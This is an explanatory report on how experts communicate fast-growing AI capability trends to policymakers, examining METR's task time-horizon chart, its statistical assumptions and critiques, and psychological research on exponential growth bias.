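# Communicating exponential AI trends and uncertain futures to policymakers

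## What do officials need from an expert, and why does a growth trend not supply it?

Much expert advice to governments about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from a growth trend. Researchers find that some quantity, such as the computing power used to train an AI system or the length of the tasks a system can finish, doubles every few months. Advisers then argue that governments should prepare before the effects arrive. But officials work with statutes, budgets and deadlines, and experts disagree about how long the growth will last. Research on how to explain such trends to officials comes from psychology, forecasting and technology policy, and some of the most useful evidence comes from people who have briefed them.

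Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the ability of AI systems to break into computers doubles every five months. The minister asks what she should do, by what date, and which law gives her the power to do it. She can't get any of those answers from the doubling time. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, describes a similar problem in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025. He recalls making a point in a meeting and being told, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice". He concedes that the theory was the easier part. He and others had written it down in 2019 and 2020, but getting the government to act on it took until 2022.

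### What a growth trend states

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each equal period, while linear growth adds a constant amount. Suppose an AI system can complete one-hour tasks today, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every six months. That length would reach 4 hours after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. If it instead grew by one hour every six months, it would reach 7 hours after three years.

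The six months in this example is the doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. With a starting value *N*₀ and a doubling time *d*, the value after a time *t* is *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting *t* to 12 months gives the yearly growth factor, which most listeners find easier to understand. A quantity that doubles every five months grows about 5.3 times a year, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times.

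Analysts usually draw such growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. The values 1, 4, 16 and 64 are then evenly spaced, and the growth appears as a straight line. This makes it easy to see whether the rate has held, and also easy to extend the line past the last data point. Extending a fitted trend beyond the data, on the assumption that it continues, is called extrapolation. If the measurements in the example stop today, the 64-hour figure depends on an assumption about three years of research, investment and chip supply. The line looks the same before and after the last measurement, so readers cannot tell from it which part is extrapolated.

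A chart can also be accurate about a quantity that matters little. *Beyond the AI hype*, a Centre for Future Generations primer for policymakers and their staff, addresses questions the think tank encountered in its work with policymakers and in the wider debate, including "Is AI actually improving or just getting better at taking tests?" The primer answers that the improvement is real and cites trials with doctors and consultants, but it concedes that a high mark on a bar exam does not show that a system can practise law. An official has good reason to establish what a chart measures before considering how steeply it rises.

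### Who is asking

The word "official" covers people with very different powers. Countries differ, but the division of labour is roughly this:

| Audience | What they can decide | Staff and time |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Statutes, budgets, the subjects of hearings | A small office that covers every subject; a major law takes years |
| Legislators' staff | Which questions, amendments and briefings reach the member | Often one person with several portfolios, and hours or days for a topic |
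| Civil servants | Options for ministers, guidance, spending within an approved budget | Teams with subject knowledge, tied to the budget year and to talks between departments |
| Regulators | Rules, licences, inspections and penalties, within the powers a statute grants | Technical specialists where the budget allows; procedures that run for months or years |
| Ministers and their political advisers | Priorities, executive action, which bills go forward | A whole department to call on, but very little time for any one subject |

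A claim that is useful to one official may be useless to another. A regulator with no statutory power over a technology can only pass on a warning about it, and a legislator who has the power may have no staff able to judge the warning. Officials also need money to enforce the rules they write. Buchanan, who worked on US controls on chip exports, says he never heard what he considers the best argument against them, which is that the government could write the rules but not enforce them because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible, has too little money. He rejects that argument but grants that enforcement raises real questions, and says he would have strengthened enforcement.

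HKS Student Policy Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth* observes that policymakers are used to thinking in finite terms such as laws, budgets and programmes. When advice comes in another form, officials have to translate it into terms they know. *The Policy Playbook*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that leaders may rely on familiar levers or put their own agency's domain first. A trend that doesn't indicate who should act encourages this, so an export-control office sees a case for export controls and a research funder sees a case for grants.

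### The four parts of a concrete claim

In this report, a concrete claim names a quantity or event, a date or condition, a degree of confidence, and a decision it bears on, so that an official can check it or act on it. Statements about AI trends often lack all four. In 2026, OpenAI summed up its case for new safeguards with the line "AI is advancing quickly, and policy needs to move with it." Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but it doesn't propose anything a committee could vote on.

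The passage around that line is more specific. It expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach the current frontier, and it speaks of a limited period in which defenders can strengthen critical systems. A concrete claim in the same spirit might run as follows, with figures invented for the purpose:

> There is a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, anyone will be able to download an AI system that succeeds in at least half its attempts at network intrusions that take a skilled human a full working week. The health committee should decide in this year's budget whether to replace hospital software that its makers no longer fix.

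An official can now disagree with one part and keep the rest. She may think 70% is far too high but that even a 20% chance justifies replacing the software, or she may accept the forecast and prefer a different remedy. In January 2028, anyone can check whether the event happened. The adviser could also replace the date with a condition ("once such a system appears"), which avoids having to guess the timing but requires somebody to watch for the event.

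Of the four parts, a trend line supplies the quantity and, if the extrapolation holds, a date. How well the line fits past data is not a measure of confidence in its future, because a shortage of chips or money that hasn't happened yet isn't in the data. The decision has to come from knowledge of hospitals, budgets and law, which the person who drew the chart may not have. Being concrete also has risks, since the invented figure of 70% looks like knowledge even when it is a judgement, and a claim with a date can be publicly proven wrong, which a vague phrase like "advancing quickly" avoids.

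### The evidence dilemma

Even when an expert's claim is well made, officials must decide what to do with limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that makes no policy recommendations, calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable to serious damage.

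Part of the cause is how quickly AI is improving. According to the review, which covers evidence up to December 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. A major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while a bill is still in committee.

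Evidence about AI's effects comes in slowly because tests before release poorly predict how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, so a chart of those scores would not have shown the difference.

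Companies hold much of the existing evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model did in internal tests. They don't disclose much of this, partly for legitimate commercial and security reasons. The leading companies also work with internal systems more capable than those they sell. Several jurisdictions have begun to require disclosures and incident reports, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say how useful these measures are.

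Of the items in this list, a growth trend covers only speed. It can persuade an official that waiting is risky, but it does not show which harm will come or whether a given measure would prevent it. An official who legislates on the trend alone takes on the full risk of acting too early. Critics of early regulation have a good point here, and so do advocates who reply that the missing evidence will not emerge on its own while companies hold it.

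The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Society could easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. His version of the problem depends on entrenchment, so it would hold even for a technology that developed slowly. He proposed putting less weight on forecasting and more on keeping the ability to correct a technology later.

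### Trend charts in policy advice

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) set the pattern for charts of AI growth. It estimated that the computing power used in the largest well-known training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the historical pace for computer chips known as Moore's Law, it would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI said its estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two or three and warned that past trends cannot show how long growth will last. It still concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to start at once. This gave officials a reason to act quickly but few specific measures to approve. In a later addendum, OpenAI came closer to proposing a decision, saying that policymakers should consider increasing funding for academic research because some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive.

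Growth in training compute soon fell below the trend. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the old trend implied around ten doublings. These are one person's estimates, but ten doublings multiply compute by about a thousand, so no plausible estimation error could explain the gap. CSET also judged the trend unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty.

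Without using a growth trend, Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020) summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The sentence is useful to officials because it names computing power, algorithms and data, which a government might act on. His Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published the same year, argued that policy debate neglected computing power despite the leverage it gave states over one another.

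In 2021 Buchanan joined a small White House group that shared this view. He told ChinaTalk that he held it then as a hypothesis he "couldn't prove to anyone". He had been convinced by the scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the computing power put into it. In October 2022, after a long process between agencies, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The trend had convinced the advisers, but by Buchanan's account the public justification began with nuclear weapons and cryptology, which didn't depend on any forecast about AI. The hard work was in details that no trend could settle, such as which measure of chip performance the rule should use. Buchanan says they would have done better to start in 2022 with the measure they adopted in 2023. He is judging his own policy, and his interviewer reminded him that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after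 the controls began.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments set up public bodies to measure AI continuously, as statistical offices measure inflation, instead of depending on other people's charts. They cited Moore's Law as a trend that had helped planners estimate how much computation a given sum would buy in a given year. Their examples tie a measurement to a decision. If AI tools for attacking computer networks were advancing much faster than tools for defending them, a government could move money to defence. If a facial recognition system worked worse for some groups of people, a regulator could test it against a known standard. They predicted that without such capacity, AI products would keep surprising lawmakers, who would respond with hurried and imprecise laws.

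Their plan relied on published research and products on the open market, and they expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. *The Closing Window* (2026) instead calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew of it. Even if companies reported all their data, officials could still lack the information they need because, as the paper acknowledges, benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter and the study of how AI might cause harm is at an early stage.

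In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published the chart that has since dominated such briefings. It plots the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, which doubles about every seven months. An essay in HKS Student Policy Review recommends the chart to policymakers as a concrete way to follow AI progress and anticipate its effects on work and regulation, though it expects limits on power, chips and data to slow growth eventually. The essay urges them to avoid onerous regulation and let markets allocate the capital. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also starts from doubling times, seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, but argues for government action on transparency because people outside the leading companies understand so little of what drives the progress. The two sets of advisers agree that growth is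 fast but disagree about how far to trust markets and companies with it, and measuring the doubling time will not resolve that disagreement.

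## How does a trend line become a date, and what is lost on the way?

METR's chart of task lengths helped set off calls for slower AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They also point out that the chart's vertical axis shows a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. An adviser who uses the chart to tell a minister when AI will be able to do a month's work relies on every choice behind that estimate and makes several more to reach a date.

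### From timed tasks to a fitted line

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that hosts the chart, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives extreme values less weight. The current set has 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human time for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

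Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system attempts each task several times without human help, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks, but their success rate can vary greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

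METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones. Slightly rearranged, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the probability *p* of success on a task of length *t* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the system's 50% time horizon. In general, a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* came to 11 hours 59 minutes. The model did not work for 12 hours to earn that figure. AI systems usually finish the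 tasks they can do several times faster than people, and the horizon measures how hard the tasks are.

Only the last step uses release dates. METR plots the horizon *h* of each leading system on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × date. The doubling time is 1/*b*. Nothing in the earlier steps forces the growth to look exponential, because they don't use dates. Nguyen and Fithian propose several changes to those steps but do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

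The slope depends on where the fit starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The slope also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

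### From the line to a date

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. The horizon has to grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings, to reach that length. Multiplying 3.8 by a doubling time and counting forward from February 2026 gives a date. The table lists the dates for all three doubling times, first at 50% success and then at 80%.

| Doubling time | Period of the fit | A working month at 50% success | A working month at 80% success |
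|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | February 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates come from simple arithmetic and are not METR forecasts. The doubling times date from January 2026, before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it, so correcting the doubling times as well would probably make the dates slightly later.

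The 80% column comes from setting *p* to 0.8 in the same formula, which gives a length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon and 7.2 doublings short of a working month. If both horizons grow at the same rate, as they roughly have so far, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by 10 to 22 months.

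The 80% horizon is itself uncertain. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double it for recent models. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for how widely tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He estimated the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on a randomly chosen task at about 50 seconds, compared with the 15 minutes METR had reported. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model he had built gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

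An adviser also has to choose a starting point, and this matters more than it seems. In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues predicted that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real work. They extended the fitted line, which reaches 167 hours in 2030. The last row of the table uses almost the same doubling time but gives February 2028, because it starts from Opus 4.6, which lies far above the old line. This assumes that the recent jump is permanent and that growth then returns to its earlier pace. An adviser could defend those assumptions, but a reader who sees only "doubling every 196 days" would not know about them. Starting the fit later also gives an earlier date. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR noted that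 using only data from 2024 and 2025 brought the forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years.

Errors in the starting point have a limited effect on the date. METR's 95% confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and a horizon of 6 or 24 hours instead of 12 would move the date by one doubling time, which is three months in the first row and six and a half in the last. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by 3.8, because the projection covers 3.8 doublings. For the fit since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which by itself puts the date anywhere from March to October 2027. An official with time for only one question about the chart should ask which years the doubling time comes from.

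*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, shows how to label such dates. It extends METR's trend lines to tasks that take a working day, week, month and year, and describes the results as what follows if the trend continues, "not a forecast of product replacement". It also notes that its uncertainty bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. An adviser could similarly write that, if the pace since 2023 holds, AI systems will by mid-2027 succeed in half their attempts at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a working month. The adviser would still have to add a degree of confidence and a decision.

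### What a headline leaves out

In a headline, the first row of the table might become "AI will do a month's work by January 2027". Much is lost after publication. Marcus observed in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper did not claim to cover tasks in general, but that social media posts about it did. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, published a note on METR's website because he thought many people overstated the measurements' precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

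People who turn a trend line into a date usually drop the success rate first. Kwa writes that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure rates that high. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty, and METR has 228 tasks in total.

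The headline also extends a result about software tasks to all work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap still holds and both kinds of work improve at the fastest rate in the table, screen work would reach a horizon of one working month 16 to 19 months after software does. Even within software, METR measures a task by how long it takes a newcomer to the project. On some issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR had hired. A minister who hears "a month's work" probably thinks of a month for her own experienced staff. At those ratios, the same work would take the outsiders 5 to 18 months, which adds another 7 to 12 months to the date.

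Confidence intervals are easy to drop because the chart looks regular. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, though AI news often consists of such comparisons.

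Finally, METR has not tested any month-long tasks, though a reader of the headline would assume it had. Its longest task takes about 30 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. The data were also thin at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original set, and that range decided how the leading models of 2025 ranked. Month-long work may also differ in kind, since most of it involves other people, and none of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a colleague or manager. Kwa points out that it is therefore unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. It could describe a system that works for years under a manager, or one that needs no manager.

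### An exponential or an S-curve?

Every date in the table assumes that the line stays straight on a logarithmic scale. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling-off just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models by release date, the newest from November 2025. METR also uses a logistic curve, but at an earlier step, to relate success to task length. A logistic curve grows like an exponential at first, but after an inflection point it gains less each month and approaches a ceiling. Their fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

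They call this an alternative, not a rebuttal, and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. A later version, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has the blunter title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still describes the aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are, so the title is also stronger than the text.

METR defends the exponential on two grounds. For models released up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also says it has seen no sign of slowing, and that without one, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings for a logistic curve. The algebra bears this out. A logistic curve has the form

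*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the date of the inflection and *k* the early growth rate. Long before *t*₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), which is an ordinary exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves that expression unchanged. Early data can therefore show how fast the horizon is growing, but they can't distinguish a ceiling of a week from a ceiling of a year.

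Ge and colleagues obtained a definite ceiling partly because they measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so an error of a few seconds on GPT-2 barely affects the fit, and a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine the curve. They acknowledge that this makes it unfair to compare how well the two curves fit.

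Models outside the preprint's data allow a rough test of its logistic curve, which levels off at twice its value at the inflection. On the task set the preprint used, METR's estimates around the inflection were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve should level off at between three and four hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set, and had added it to the chart seven weeks before the preprint appeared. That result alone proves little because its interval is wide. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new set, or 7 hours 11 minutes counting only the tasks that METR has kept private. Even if the new tasks raised the ceiling by 55%, as they raised the estimate for GPT-5, it would be only about six hours. On the best estimates, growth did not level off where the simple curve implied.

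Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which has held up better because its distinctive prediction comes later. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the practice of training models to work through a problem in steps before they answer. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to do so in June 2026. A new component can keep the total growing exponentially while an earlier one levels off, so in this model steady growth depends on further breakthroughs. The model's curve stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Opus 4.6 came in well above both curves, but METR's chart has no results recent enough to test the flattening.

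Moss reached a similar conclusion about what the data can show. He fitted four shapes to METR's results up to December 2025: a steady exponential, two curves that accelerate, and one that saturates. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed, and the saturating curve almost never reached a one-month time horizon. Kwa mentions one argument for acceleration, which is that a fully general AI would have no limit on its time horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential. He adds that one assumption about how quickly doubling times shorten can move a date in the *AI 2027* team's forecasts anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

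Doubling the length of a task may not make it harder for AI systems by the same amount at every point on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. A tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks beyond the current range will follow the old pattern, and think more flat or steep stretches are possible.

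For now, METR's chart can't settle the question. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, from October 2026, still has that model as the chart's last point. If growth has slowed or accelerated since then, the chart would not show it. If a system completes month-long tasks in January 2027, METR will need new tasks to confirm it. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so 30 tasks of a working month each would mean paying for about ten years of skilled work.

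### How good are the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, published by the newsletter Transformer, Witkin argues that the chart can't be fixed. He mainly criticizes the human completion times that define its vertical axis. METR had about three successful attempts per task in its main set, many by the same people, whom it recruited largely through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, and although it offered bonuses for speed, only the fastest person on each task received one. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a substantial part of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that the human times are inflated, which inflates the AI horizons too.

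Other errors would make the hours too low. Ho (2025) thought in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early to move on to better-paid tasks. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its times, and Kwa says that counting them would make the times longer. Nobody has worked out the net effect, so Witkin is right that the hours on the axis are uncertain but has not shown by how much they are too high.

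METR's defenders usually reply that the trend matters more than the level. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the line moves down and its slope stays the same. Witkin answers that the factor probably varies. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would narrow the range of task times and lengthen the doubling time. He also warns that systems may have seen some tasks in training, since almost two thirds of the tasks in the main set carry some risk of this. He adds that METR's confidence intervals reflect changes in the selection of tasks but not errors in the human times.

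METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but its papers address several of these points. Kwa argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the doubling time. A rough calculation partly supports him. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated its longest tasks fivefold and its shortest not at all, about 11 would remain, and a doubling time of 196 days would become roughly 240. That would delay a projected date by months, but growth would still be exponential. The 89-day figure covers fewer doublings, so the same error would change it more. Kwa says his METR colleague Tom Cunningham has raised this problem. People have not timed most of the long tasks, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

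To check whether leaked tasks had affected its results, METR recalculated the horizons without the 15% of its tasks that are public. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can influence a result, since Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public AI research problems.

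Witkin's criticisms weaken claims about hours much more than claims about growth. All the systems are tested on the same tasks and compared with the same human times, and the newer systems pass many more tasks, which errors in the human times cannot explain. He goes too far when he says that we learn almost nothing from the chart, but he is right that a phrase like "tasks that take humans five hours" sounds more exact than three people per task can justify. A reader commenting on the article usefully suggested that critics could write down how much they expect the times to change under a different sample and payment scheme, so that someone could run the test.

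### From a benchmark to an effect

Even if the chart were completely accurate, an official would still need to know what it implies for jobs or the security of hospitals. Ho illustrated the problem in May 2025, when the best systems had a horizon of about an hour, by asking why people were still writing emails, since most take less than an hour to write.

He gives three reasons. The first is the choice of field. He notes that a chart based on chess would have shown computers with horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, but would have predicted nothing about office work. The second is reliability. Extending the fitted curve to 99% success would have cut the one-hour horizon of 2025 to less than a minute, although METR warns that the data can't support such figures. The third is context, which matters most for email. A system can write a fluent reply, but it doesn't know what two people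 agreed over lunch or which opportunities its user would turn down. Giving it that knowledge might mean recording people's conversations, which would raise legal and social problems, and a doubling time doesn't measure how fast those get solved.

Kwa also points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. To estimate the effect on productivity, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing the system, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest by hand. METR's tests also suggest that automatic scoring overstates what AI systems can do, since their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole.

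For security, the 50% figure is in some ways more alarming. A hospital that relies on an AI system needs it to work nearly every time, but an attacker who can easily try again may be satisfied with one success in two, or in ten. Repeated attempts help less than this suggests, because a system that fails once will often keep failing. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system tried the same task several times, the results were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases. METR's tasks are also more forgiving than a real intrusion. They include no opponents, whereas a real network may have defenders who notice the intruder and respond. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and their environments mostly stay the same unless the system changes them. An adviser to a health committee should therefore treat the chart as a reason to commission tests on realistic networks, not as an estimate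 of how many hospitals will be breached.

All these gaps suggest that the chart overstates the near-term effects of AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation understates them over longer periods. He accepts that it often works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but objects that it misses tasks AI cannot yet do at all, which he expects to produce most of the economic gains. As evidence, he reproduces a table of what AI could do from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025. Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. He finds this reasonable for slightly better versions of existing language models, but far too low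 for systems that learn to do new kinds of work.

Erdil's alternative is to reason from the human brain, which shows that a given task is possible with a certain amount of computation, leaving the problem of finding a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that the computation this search might need is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between what the field has already spent and an upper limit based on evolution. That gives about a 20% chance of success by 2030, which he halves to allow for errors in the model, although he thinks the true figure is significantly higher than 10%. An official could not check that assumption against any record, whereas she can compare METR's line with the next measurement. But his historical point doesn't depend on the calculation. An agency that plans for 2035 by listing the tasks AI partly does today would leave out robotics and most physical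 work, for which, as he notes, there were no good benchmarks and so no trend to extend.

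## Do people misjudge exponential growth, and does presentation help?

People who hear a doubling time often guess where it leads by intuition, even though the arithmetic is simple. Experiments since the 1970s have found that these guesses are far too low. Psychologists call the error exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth by treating it as closer to linear than it is. If officials share this bias, an adviser can describe a trend accurately and still leave them expecting far too little growth.

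### How large is the error?

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. Participants saw a series of figures that grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year and estimated the figure for 1979, the tenth year. Continuing the series would have given about 22,000, but 90% of participants answered less than half of that. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that a model in which people apply a constant but much too small growth rate fits such answers well. For a quantity that doubles every period, the typical fitted values correspond to perceived growth of roughly 15% a period or less.

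As the title of the 1978 paper indicates, people did not extrapolate better when they saw more of the series, so adding earlier years to a chart helps little. Showing the inverse of a growing quantity works better. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when they extrapolated a falling quantity instead of a rising one. About a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers gave the correct answer. In advice on AI, this would mean showing how fast the price of a given level of performance falls instead of how much more performance a dollar buys.

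In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked the bias to household finance, using American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Given a loan and its monthly repayments, 98% of people underestimated the interest rate. Those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and had less wealth. Stango and Zinman later found that the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar rates when the law required lenders to disclose a standard annual rate and the authorities enforced that requirement. A rule about presentation may therefore have protected borrowers without correcting their bias.

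Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that the surveys measured the bias with a single unpaid question that took several steps of arithmetic. To measure it more directly, they asked 569 people ten questions about savings and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. The participants came from a panel chosen to represent the US population. They had a week to answer and could use a calculator or ask a friend. One question amounted to asking what $100 would be worth after growing by 10% a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, and someone who ignored compounding would say $300.

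### A formula for the bias

To score the answers, Levy and Tasoff used a model with one parameter, α, which measures how accurately a person perceives compounding. If a quantity grows at a rate *i* in each of *T* periods, a person with accuracy α expects it to grow by a factor of

(1 + α*i*)^*T* + (1 − α)*iT*

The person behaves as if only part of the interest compounded and the rest was set aside, earning nothing. With α = 1, the second term disappears and the person's estimate is exactly right. With α = 0, the formula becomes 1 + *iT*, which is linear growth.

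For ten doublings, *i* is 1 and *T* is 10, so the formula becomes (1 + α)^10 + 10(1 − α). Someone who perceives compounding accurately (α = 1) expects growth by a factor of 1,024, and someone who thinks linearly (α = 0) expects a factor of 11. Someone halfway between them (α = 0.5) expects 57.7 + 5, or about 63, which is only 6% of the correct factor.

About a third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were fully accurate. The median was 0.53, and someone with that α would expect ten doublings to multiply a quantity by about 75. Education made no difference. The 6% of participants who reported using an online calculator did much better, with a median of 0.96.

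Linear thinking causes only modest errors with ordinary savings. Over 20 years at 5%, someone who thinks linearly underestimates the final sum by a quarter, but over ten doublings they miss 99% of it. People who know compounding only from a savings account have therefore had little chance to notice how wrong their intuition can be.

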